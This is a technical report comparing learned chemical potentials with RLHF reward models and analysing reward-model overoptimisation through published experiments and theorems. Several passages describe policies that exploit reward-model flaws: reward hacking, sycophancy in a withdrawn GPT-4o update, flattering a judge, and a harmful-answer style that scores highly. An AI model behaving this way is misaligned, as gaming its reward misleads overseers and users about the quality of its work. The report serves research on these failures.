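# Where molecular-modelling analogies to reward-model overoptimisation break down

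## Learned potentials, learned reward models and the argument from one to the other

Computational chemists and AI developers both use fitted functions in place of an evaluator that is too slow to consult at every step. A chemist simulating a molecule needs the forces on its atoms, and trustworthy forces come from a quantum-mechanical calculation that can take minutes or hours. A developer training a language model to give better answers needs a judgement of each answer, and people judge slowly. Both collect a limited number of evaluations, fit a fast function to them and then use that function instead. The chemist's function is called a learned potential, and the developer's is called a reward model. This report uses "the reference" for the slow but trusted evaluator, whether it is a quantum calculation or a human judge.

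A learned potential or a learned reward model can do well on test data and then fail when a simulation or a training run depends on it. Chemists have fitted neural networks to quantum calculations since the 1990s. To catch such failures, they routinely look for cases where the fit is doubtful, run the quantum calculation on those cases, and fit again. Whether this method will work for reward models depends on details of the two procedures that their shared outline omits.

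### Energies, forces and learned potentials

A potential energy surface assigns an energy to every arrangement of a given set of atoms. It is called a surface because, with two coordinates, it can be drawn as a landscape in which stable molecules sit in valleys and a chemical reaction crosses a pass from one valley to the next. Most surfaces have more coordinates. A molecule of N atoms has 3N position coordinates, but six are redundant (five for linear molecules) because shifting or rotating the whole molecule doesn't change its energy. Water needs three: two bond lengths and an angle.

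The forces are the negative slope of the energy surface, F = −∂E/∂R, where E is the energy and R stands for the atomic positions, so they point downhill. For a spring with energy ½kx², this gives −kx. A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a small step according to Newton's second law, and repeats. A structural optimisation program ignores velocities and moves the atoms downhill until they reach the bottom of a valley.

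Even one point on the surface is hard to compute. *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (Käser, Vazquez-Salazar and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. One holds the nuclei still, because they are far heavier than the electrons (the Born–Oppenheimer approximation), solves the Schrödinger equation for the electrons, and adds the electrical repulsion between the nuclei. Exact solutions exist only for systems with a single electron. With more, the electrons repel one another, so the wavefunction depends on all their positions together. Water has ten electrons, so computing each point on its three-coordinate surface involves a wavefunction of thirty coordinates.

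Density functional theory (DFT) gets round this by working with the density of electrons in space, which is a function of three coordinates however many electrons there are. Nobody knows a usable exact formula for one of the energy terms, so it has to be approximated, and different versions of DFT do this differently. DFT is still slow. The computation needed for a conventional DFT calculation grows roughly with the cube of the system's size, and that for more accurate methods, such as coupled cluster, grows far more steeply. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (Jacobs, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one recent year about 40% of the UK's academic supercomputing went on DFT, most of it for molecular dynamics.

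Molecular dynamics takes a lot of computing time because each step covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. If every step needed one minute of DFT, simulating a nanosecond would take almost two years. *Actively learning costly reward functions for reinforcement learning* (Eberhard, Metni and colleagues, 2024) assumes that one pass through a neural network takes a millisecond. At that speed, the same simulation would take about seventeen minutes.

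A learned potential is such a network, or some other flexible function, that takes atomic positions and element types and returns a total energy. Most designs write the total as a sum of contributions from single atoms, each of which depends on that atom's surroundings. The forces usually follow by differentiation, although some of the best recent potentials predict them separately. The fitting is regression. For each arrangement in the training set the reference, nearly always DFT, supplies one energy and three force components per atom, and the program adjusts the function's parameters to make a sum of squared errors small:

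loss = Σ [ (E_learned − E_DFT)² + λ |F_learned − F_DFT|² ]

The weight λ balances the two kinds of error. Forces make up most of the data, since an arrangement of 50 atoms yields one energy and 150 force components. The energy gives the surface's height at that point, and the forces give its slope. Jacobs and colleagues put the typical error of the fitted potential between a few and a few tens of meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. For comparison, the thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV.

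### Reward models and the policies that train on them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. In the original form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reference is a person. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show an annotator two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer.

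The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a paper of 1952, turns scores into probabilities of such choices. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting means finding the scores that make annotators' choices most probable. In practice, a developer replaces a pretrained language model's output layer with one that yields a single number, then adjusts the parameters on batches of comparisons.

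The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Energies, like scores, have an arbitrary zero. But an electronvolt has a fixed meaning, whereas a unit of reward measures how reliably annotators pick one response over another. If every annotator mildly prefers tidy formatting, the formula scores tidy responses far above untidy ones, even though nobody thinks formatting matters much. A comparison also provides at most one bit of information, while a DFT calculation on 50 atoms returns 151 numbers.

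The reward model then takes the annotators' place in training. The AI system being trained, called the policy, is treated as a probability distribution over responses. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating this as ordinary supervised fitting with a different loss. The policy generates its own training data, so the data shifts as the policy changes.

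Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy under training and π₀ the policy at the start. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), and its unit is the nat. A policy that has not moved has a divergence of zero. A policy that keeps only the best hundredth of its starting output, in the old proportions, has a divergence of ln 100, about 4.6 nats. The number τ sets how much each nat costs. As Liu and colleagues explain, without the penalty the policy may drift far from its starting point and profit from the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. (Many papers call π₀ the "reference policy", which has nothing to do with a reference in the sense of a trusted evaluator.)

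### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned score keeps rising while quality, as measured by the reference, stalls or falls. The term in this sense comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which measured the effect with a larger reward model in place of the human judge. Early in training, both usually rise because many of the reward model's judgements are correct. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) notes that training against a fixed reward model almost always improves the policy by that model's measure, but improves it by human judgement only "for some initial period".

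Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy has become better at earning the learned score, on fresh prompts as well as old ones, but that score no longer matches what the developers wanted.

His main case is an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later because the model endorsed nearly anything users told it. A reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other rewards. The new version did well on offline benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison trials, though expert testers remarked that it felt off. The case fits the definition if expert judgement is the reference, but if the reference is what users approve of in the moment,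 quality had gone up and the learned score was tracking it.

Reward hacking means scoring highly by a strategy that the developers did not intend. It also occurs when the score comes from unit tests instead of a learned reward model. Rogero (2026) concludes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways.

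### How the parts match

| Part | Molecular modelling | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A quantum calculation, usually DFT | A human judge; sometimes a test suite, or an AI grader (a language model that scores another model's output) |
| Answer to one query | An energy and three force components per atom | Typically a choice between two responses |
| Learned model | Learned potential | Reward model |
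| Search process | Molecular dynamics or structural optimisation moves atoms along the learned forces | Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards high learned scores |
| Failure | Atoms reach arrangements where the learned energy is badly wrong | The learned score rises while quality by the reference stalls or falls |
| Remedy | Run DFT on the doubtful arrangements and refit | Collect new judgements on the doubtful responses and refit |

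Failures of learned potentials can be easier to notice than failures of learned reward models. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) deals with artificial bumps in learned energy landscapes, which make simulations crash when bonds stretch or break. Simulations can also have less obvious errors, but an overoptimised policy's errors are nearly always hard to notice, since it produces fluent text with excellent scores and nothing halts the run.

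### The argument from analogy

Parts of the argument have been published. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) call the match between learned simulators and reward models "a perfect analogy", but their simulators are world models for control tasks such as balancing a pole, not molecular models.

Eberhard and colleagues come closer to chemistry, treating both DFT and human judgement as slow rewards. A human verdict takes about a minute, and some calculations take longer. They train a network to approximate the slow calculation, update it with new labels during training, and report speed-ups of 50 to 3,000 times in molecular and aerofoil design. They call human feedback "a special case" because it "cannot be parallelized". That is an odd reason, since a developer can hire a hundred annotators, although their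 opinions will not all match those of a single judge.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) post-train a generator of molecular shapes with a learned potential instead of DFT as the training signal, so in this case the learned potential is itself the reward model. The chemists' remedies should carry over with little trouble, because DFT is still the reference. It is harder to show that they carry over when the reference is a person.

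No published work appears to make that claim with all the premises it needs. The version below is a reconstruction that nobody in particular holds.

1. Low error on held-out data (reference data that played no part in the fit) does not guarantee good behaviour in use, in either field. Cubuk and Schoenholz (2020), in *Adversarial Forces of Physical Models*, trained a network on silica energies from an analytic formula until its test error was 5.1 meV per atom. After 30 steps of structural optimisation under the network's own forces, the error was more than five times as large. For reward models, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved that a sufficiently low test error does rule out a bad policy, but that for any fixed test error there are realistic data distributions under which a bad policy remains possible.

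2. The search presses on errors in a comparable way. Minimising a learned energy draws atoms towards arrangements whose learned energy is too low, and maximising a learned score draws a policy towards responses whose score is too high. Cubuk and Schoenholz show how this happens with atoms. The gradient of the squared energy error is 2(E_true − E_learned)(F_learned − F_true). Near the bottom of a valley the true force almost vanishes, so the gradient is roughly a multiple of the learned force, and wherever the learned energy is too low, following that force makes the error grow. For reward models the pressure is more direct still: the forum post *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes exploiting the overseer as "part of the training objective".

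3. Prior knowledge limits errors far from the data. A chemist knows before any fitting that turning a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and that atoms repel strongly at very short range, and can build both facts into the function. The argument needs something that does the same work for scores of text. The pretrained language model inside the reward model is the obvious candidate.

4. The reference gives one stable answer. Two runs of the same DFT calculation with the same settings agree to within numerical tolerance. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and different from one annotator to the next. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for noise, but it supposes a single true score underneath.

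5. One can rank the reference's own errors and correct them. DFT is an approximation, and a chemist who doubts it can check a sample of its results with coupled cluster, which is costlier and usually more accurate.

6. New labels are available wherever the fit needs them, at a known cost. DFT accepts almost any arrangement of atoms, including absurd ones, and the bill in computing time is fairly predictable.

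7. Disagreement shows where the fit needs them. Chemists often train a committee, several models on the same task, and treat a wide spread in their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Early work on RLHF chose its comparisons in the same way. *Targeting Misalignment* (2025) proposes a related signal, and sends annotators only those question-and-answer pairs on which the base policy and the reward model conflict.

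8. The reference does not react to what it judges. The output of a DFT calculation depends on the atomic positions and the settings, and a simulated molecule has no means of changing how DFT works.

Conclusion: the chemists' loop of "fit, search, flag, recompute, refit" will keep a reward model accurate wherever training takes the policy.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that the two fields have a similar problem. The published comparisons support these two premises best, which may be why the analogy looks stronger than it is. Similar problems can have quite different solutions, so the argument needs the other six premises to show that a solution from one field works in the other. Each of those six, if false, harms the loop in a different way.

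If errors far from the data are unbounded, each refit may fix one region and leave another just as bad, so the loop needs many more rounds. Those rounds become impractical if labels are expensive or slow to arrive. If all the models in the committee make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the mistake isn't flagged and the loop stops too early. If the reference is unstable, the reward model learns an average of conflicting opinions, and if the reference has errors nobody can correct, the reward model learns those too. More money or better annotators would help with most of these problems.

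The problem is worse when the reference reacts to what it is labelling, as a judge can. Some responses might win approval by flattering the judge or by sounding surer than they should, and the search finds them because they score well. Even if the flag works as intended and sends them for relabelling, the judge approves of them again. The new labels record that approval as quality, and the refitted reward model scores such responses higher than before. The loop does exactly what it does in chemistry, but every extra round makes the reward model worse.

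## Low error on held-out data and failure in use

The two fields agree most on the first premise, that a learned function can do well on held-out data and still fail in use. Chemists have clearer experiments because they can run a simulation with a learned potential for hundreds of thousands of steps and compare the outcome with a simulation that used the reference throughout.

### Nine potentials for water

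In *Forces are not Enough*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained nine designs of learned potential on small organic molecules, liquid water, a small peptide and a solid lithium conductor. They measured each potential's force error on held-out data, as was customary, and then ran molecular dynamics with that potential.

The water data came from a one-nanosecond simulation of 64 molecules with the reference, which produced 100,000 snapshots. In the main version of the test, 10,000 snapshots were used for training and validation and another 10,000 for measuring the error, all from the same trajectory. Each potential was then used to run five simulations of half a nanosecond (500,000 steps) each. The reference was a simple classical formula for water, not a quantum calculation, so the potentials had to match a fairly easy function from noise-free data, and quantum mechanics can't explain their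 failures.

Fu and colleagues needed to detect failure without running the reference at every step. For water they used the radial distribution function, which shows how the density of atoms varies with distance from a given atom and barely changes in a liquid at equilibrium. They averaged this curve over a picosecond and called a simulation unstable once the area between the average and the reference curve exceeded 3.0 for any pair of elements. For the organic molecules and the peptide, the criterion was any bond differing from its normal length by more than 0.5 ångström (Å); most bonds are 1 to 2 Å long. These thresholds are lax enough that realistic simulations never cross them, and no simulation that crossed one recovered.

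| Learned potential | Held-out force error (meV/Å) | Average time before failure (ps, out of 500) | Error in oxygen–oxygen curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GemNet-T | 0.7 | 25 | 0.22 |
| DimeNet | 1.4 | 30 | 0.27 |
| NequIP | 1.5 | 500 | 0.06 |
| DeepPot-SE | 5.8 | 247 | 0.07 |
| SphereNet | 16.1 | 500 | 0.89 |

GemNet-T had the lowest force error of the nine models, 0.7 meV/Å. Over an ångström of movement, that amounts to 0.7 meV, about 3% of the thermal energy at room temperature. Yet its simulated water stayed intact for only a twentieth of the planned time. SphereNet had 23 times the error and ran to the end every time, but the result wasn't much like water. Its oxygen–oxygen curve was the worst of the nine, and its diffusion coefficient, which measures how fast molecules wander, was off by 2.23 when the correct value was 2.3. NequIP was both accurate and stable, so there is no necessary trade-off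 between the two.

GemNet-T's simulations still failed early with more data. With 90,000 snapshots, its error was still 0.7 and its simulations lasted 20 picoseconds. DeepPot-SE did benefit from more data. Its simulations lasted 108 picoseconds with 1,000 snapshots, 247 with 10,000, and the full 500 with 90,000. Its force error over the same three datasets went from 6.7 to 5.8 to 5.9, so the measure people usually report barely reflected the improvement that mattered, which was in how long the simulations lasted.

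Force error on held-out data has some value, but how much seems to depend heavily on the system. On the lithium conductor, most potentials finished their runs, and a lower force error went with a better estimate of how fast the lithium moves. NequIP had the lowest force error on all four organic molecules and never failed on any of them. GemNet-T completed all six of its peptide simulations.

Newer potentials train on far larger and more varied datasets. *MLIPAudit* (Wehrhan, Walewski and colleagues, 2025) scored several of them on up to fourteen tasks, some static comparisons of energies and others simulations of liquids and proteins. A potential gets 1 for an error within a set tolerance, and the score drops steeply beyond that. The highest average was 0.70, which the public model UMA-Small reached on the twelve tasks it completed and potentials trained by InstaDeep, the company that built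 the test, reached on all fourteen. Three InstaDeep potentials trained on a narrower dataset of only four elements completed four tasks and averaged 0.10. Because the averages mix static and simulated tasks, they don't show how often simulations still collapse. But Wehrhan and colleagues hold that, three years after the water results, energy and force errors still only weakly predict how a potential behaves in a long simulation.

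### How a small error grows

In a simulation, the predicted forces determine where the atoms will be at the next step, and so which arrangement the potential must handle next. Suppose the learned potential repels two water molecules slightly too weakly when they come unusually close. They then move closer than they would under the true forces. Such close pairs are rare in the training data, so the fitted function is poorly constrained there and its error is larger. The next predicted force is less accurate, and the molecules reach an arrangement unlike any in the training data. The predicted forces may then be enormous, pushing atoms into their neighbours and putting those neighbours in unfamiliar arrangements too.

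This matches what Fu and colleagues found when they examined simulations just before they collapsed. A simulation could run normally for a long time, until one small region took on an unphysical shape and the damage spread through the whole system almost at once. Shorter time steps did not help GemNet-T. Fu and colleagues suspect that including distorted arrangements in the training data would help, because a related potential became more stable in another group's work when its training set included many of them.

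Rare flaws can easily escape a held-out test. The 10,000 test snapshots contain about 1.9 million atoms, each with its own surroundings. A single 500-picosecond run contains 96 million. If a potential goes badly wrong in one set of surroundings out of ten million, the test will probably miss it and the run will probably meet it about ten times. (Successive steps of a simulation are nearly alike, so the true odds are less lopsided than this.)

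An average of error sizes also leaves out direction. The total energy of the system, as the reference would compute it, changes because of force errors at the rate

dE_ref/dt = Σ v · (F_learned − F_ref)

where v is an atom's velocity and the sum runs over all atoms. An error at right angles to an atom's motion adds no energy, while an error of the same size along the motion does. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, tested this on 474 atoms where lithium metal meets a battery electrolyte. They kept the starting arrangement and the kinetic energy fixed and changed only the direction in which the atoms set off. After a quarter of a femtosecond, one direction had produced an 11.6% larger maximum force error but 36.1% less of this unwanted energy change. A quarter of a femtosecond is far too short to tell anything about collapse.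 It does show that the size of the error cannot even rank two runs by the energy that the error adds.

### What a low test error guarantees for a reward model

Fluri and colleagues proved the equivalent result for reward models in a set of theorems, which Lukas Fluri has summarised in a forum post. They measure how badly a policy does by its regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable average reward divided by the gap between the best and worst achievable. Regret ranges from 0 for a perfect policy to 1 for the worst possible one. The reward model's error is the average gap between learned and true reward over the data distribution, as a fraction of the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error and regret, if no reward model within that error can lead to a policy with that much regret.

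The reassuring theorem is easiest to follow with one prompt and a fixed list of responses. Suppose the optimised policy settles on a response whose true reward falls short of the best by a fraction L of the range. The learned reward must have scored that response at least as high as the best one, so the reward model overrated the chosen response, underrated the best one, or both, by at least L in total. If every response makes up at least a share p of the data, these mistakes add at least p × L to the average error. An average error below p × L therefore rules out such a policy. Fluri and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for longer tasks, with some extra factors.

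The accuracy required depends on p, the share of the rarest response. If p is one in a million and the tolerable regret is 0.1, the average error must be below one ten-millionth of the reward's range. A prompt has so many possible responses that the real p is many orders of magnitude smaller, and no developer could train a reward model to the accuracy this would require.

Suppose instead that the error is fixed at some achievable level. Fluri and colleagues imagine a reward model meant to favour refusals when someone asks how to build a bomb. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one where a cat emoji replaces every space. If that style makes up one in 10,000 of the data, and the reward model scores it just above everything else but scores all other responses correctly, the average error is about 0.0001 of the reward range. Any ordinary test would pass this model, but a policy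 that maximises the learned reward will answer every such request harmfully, in the cat-emoji style.

Collecting better data doesn't always help. Among 100 harmful styles, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, because the shares of all the styles can't add up to more than 100%. If the permitted error is 1%, no data distribution is safe. The KL penalty doesn't remove the problem either. In RLHF with the penalty, a bad outcome provably remains possible whenever the starting policy gives a low enough probability to some bad response to each prompt. This condition is easy to satisfy, since language models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of the responses they could give.

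This worst-case reasoning shows that a reward model with a good test score could be disastrous, but leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce such a model. Fluri writes that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it remains to be determined how far such failures explain the actual problems of RLHF. One could use the same construction to make a learned potential with low test error but a deep hole in its energy surface at some rare arrangement of atoms. In the water simulations, ordinary training does seem to leave flaws of this kind in learned potentials, so it would be surprising if reward models had none.

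### Accuracy and the policy that results

For reward models, held-out performance usually means accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the reference. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, randomly reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the reference and the other nine as imperfect stand-ins, which gave 90 pairs.

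They optimised the policy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself, and they ran it without a KL penalty. To measure the damage they used what they call the normalised drop ratio:

(gain in reference score after optimising the stand-in) / (gain in reference score after optimising the reference itself)

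A value of 1 means that using the stand-in did not reduce the gain from training, 0 means that training produced no gain, and a negative value means that training made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that accuracy puts the policies in exactly the right order. Wen and colleagues call this weak, which seems harsh for 0.75. More worryingly, they found that reward models of similar accuracy could yield policies of quite different quality. Hardly any of the policies got worse under stronger optimisation when one reward model was the reference, but almost all did when another was.

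Testing the reward model on responses from the language model about to be trained did not improve the prediction overall. For best-of-n, the correlation was lower than with the standard benchmark, and for PPO it was slightly higher. This makes sense because those responses come from the policy before training, while the harm comes from responses it gives afterwards. For PPO, the most informative test pairs compared a highly ranked response with a middling one, and strong optimisation moves the policy towards highly ranked responses. However, the reference in these experiments was a model of the same design as the stand-ins, and the errors came mostly from random label flips. Human judgement probably differs from a reward model in more complicated ways.

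Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones did. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a good explanation of why this surprising result can happen.

Their explanation is based on reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the responses that the policy is likely to give. For example, suppose a policy gives responses A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.501 and 0.499. Both rank the pair correctly, so both are 100% accurate. But reinforcement learning makes a response more probable in proportion to how far its score lies above the policy's average. That margin is 0.4 under the first model and 0.001 under the second, so the first push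 towards A is 400 times stronger under the first. Rescaling the scores would fix this simple case, but it doesn't help when a reward model spreads its scores widely over responses that the policy almost never gives and scores the likely ones nearly the same.

Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time training needs to achieve a given gain is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets nearly every pair wrong. For example, a reward model might correctly put one excellent response far above 999 others but rank those 999 in reverse order. Its accuracy is 0.2%, but if the policy already gives the excellent response now and then, training will quickly make that response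 dominant. Because variance depends on what the policy is likely to say, a reward model can also work well for one language model and badly for another. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, support these results. In some, a learned reward model with higher variance did better than the true reward.

Slow progress is a milder problem than overoptimisation, and it has no real parallel in chemistry. Chemists measure errors in the forces, which move the atoms, so a potential with perfect forces on the arrangements that matter can't move the atoms too slowly. A reward model's accuracy measures only the order of its scores, but how fast the policy improves depends on the gaps between them. Premise 1 therefore holds even for a reward model with perfect accuracy on the usual test.

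A more direct test is to freeze the finished reward model and train a new policy on it from scratch. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) did this in small grid-like worlds and simulated control tasks in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Developers often fit a reward model while a policy trains on it, so the reward model's data comes from whatever that policy tried. McKinney and colleagues found that a new policy could fail where the original had succeeded. How badly it failed depended on the design of the reward model and the mix of behaviour in its training data. A new policy makes different mistakes as it learns, and the reward model may never have had labels for those. These tasks are very different from language tasks, but as with the water simulations, one good run doesn't prove that the learned function is sound.

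### What would a stability test for reward models measure?

A chemist can usually spot a failed simulation from its broken bonds or extreme forces, without rerunning the reference calculation. The stability test of Wehrhan and colleagues checks for sudden jumps in temperature and for hydrogen atoms that drift away. In *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024) use such signs to repair potentials automatically, without new quantum calculations. They run many simulations in parallel until a set share fail, rewind the failed ones to just before they failed, and adjust the potential until it reproduces known averages, such as the radial distribution function.

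Molecular simulations can also fail in hidden ways, and Raja and colleagues point out that one can spend too much time in unphysical states and give biased averages without ever collapsing. SphereNet's simulation of water comfortably passed the stability test, and researchers can tell it was wrong only because they know the liquid's correct structure.

Reward-model failures are usually hidden. Any reader would spot gibberish or cat emojis, but a false claim in the middle of a fluent answer may be as hard for a human judge to detect as for the reward model.

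A counterpart to the stability test would have to start by training a policy, since that is what the reward model is used for. The normalised drop ratio of Wen and colleagues does this, but it requires the reference to score every policy and a second policy to be trained directly on the reference. This takes only computing time if the reference is another reward model, but a group of people would have to score every response in an entire training run, which is the work the reward model was meant to spare them. It would take less work for people to compare the policy's new responses with its original ones at intervals during training. The result would be the distance in nats beyond which people no longer prefer the new responses, much as Fu and colleagues report stability in picoseconds.

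It would take even less work to track a few statistics, such as the length of responses or how often the policy agrees with the user, as simulators do with the radial distribution function. The analogy is weaker here because water at equilibrium has one correct curve, which should stay the same throughout the simulation, while a policy is supposed to change during training. If its responses become 40% longer, the extra length may be padding or it may be the thoroughness that people asked for, and we can't tell which from a word count.

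Some properties, however, should hold no matter how much a model improves. The sums in an answer should add up, and the verdict on an essay shouldn't depend on whether the user claims to have written it. A sharp drop in how often one of these holds would be the closest equivalent to a broken bond. But someone has to think of each check beforehand, whereas a chemist can see that a simulated molecule has broken apart without having guessed how the simulation would go wrong.

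## Overoptimisation against a fixed, noise-free judge

An experimenter can test whether overoptimisation depends on the failings of human judges by replacing the human with a judge that is consistent and can't be swayed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used such a judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mainly to save money, because fitting curves to human preferences takes many labels.

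### A reward model in place of the human

Gao and colleagues treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the true quality of a response. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to varied instructions, and the gold model labelled each pair, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train "proxies", reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

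The gold model is about as close to DFT as a judge of text can get. It can score any text with a small, known amount of compute. Premises 4 and 8 of the argument from analogy, that the judge gives one stable answer and that it does not react to what it judges, are true here by construction.

One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Selecting the best of 10 responses with a 12-million-parameter proxy gave "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Selecting from 100 responses gave a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Selecting from 30,000 gave a pothole, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model therefore also scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, which shows that a perfectly consistent judge can still be wrong.

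### The shape of the rise and fall

Single prompts are erratic like this, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The average gold score R is then

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

where the logarithm is natural and the starting policy scores 0. One unit of R is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants a and b come from fitting, and they differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. Roughly, a is the gain per unit of distance and b is the rate at which that gain wears away.

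Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trial rather than deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

The best-of-n peak is easy to find. Multiplying out gives R = ad − bd², whose slope is a − 2bd. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). As an illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats, and its height is 1. To turn nats into a number of samples, one uses

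KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 4 nats at n ≈ 147. Picking the best of 22,000 responses (9 nats) would score only 0.75, the same as picking the best of about six. At 16 nats, or some 24 million responses, the entire gain would be gone.

The formula for converting n to nats gives an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a model can give only two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is close to the true divergence when every response is very improbable, as most long responses are.

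For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), with a height of b times that distance. Gao and colleagues could keep a fixed across proxy sizes, so a better proxy has a smaller b. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7 nats to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so distance in nats is a poor basis for comparing the two methods. The formula does seem to apply beyond these two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores.

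Why does the gold score fall at all? Random error in the proxy would not be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If a response's proxy score lies s above the average, its expected gold score lies above the average by

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the observed fall mostly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after the gold model stops. They did not test this interpretation separately, but the failure it describes resembles what happens when two simulated water molecules come closer together than any pair in the training set.

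### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, while both a and b changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

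The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by today's standards.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of the model size and amount of data that produced that loss. Later work makes this look doubtful. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a frozen 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge of short stories. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories. Some gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs at every size, but the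 policies trained on them had lower peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons.

One of these policies peaked at a gold rating of 803 (on an Elo scale, as in chess) and then dropped to 501. A policy trained for just as long on the same proxy model, before that model was fitted to any gold labels, was rated 542. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of proxy differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive, so the ranking could depend on which judge they froze.

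### What the KL penalty does

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training sooner. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, widening the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

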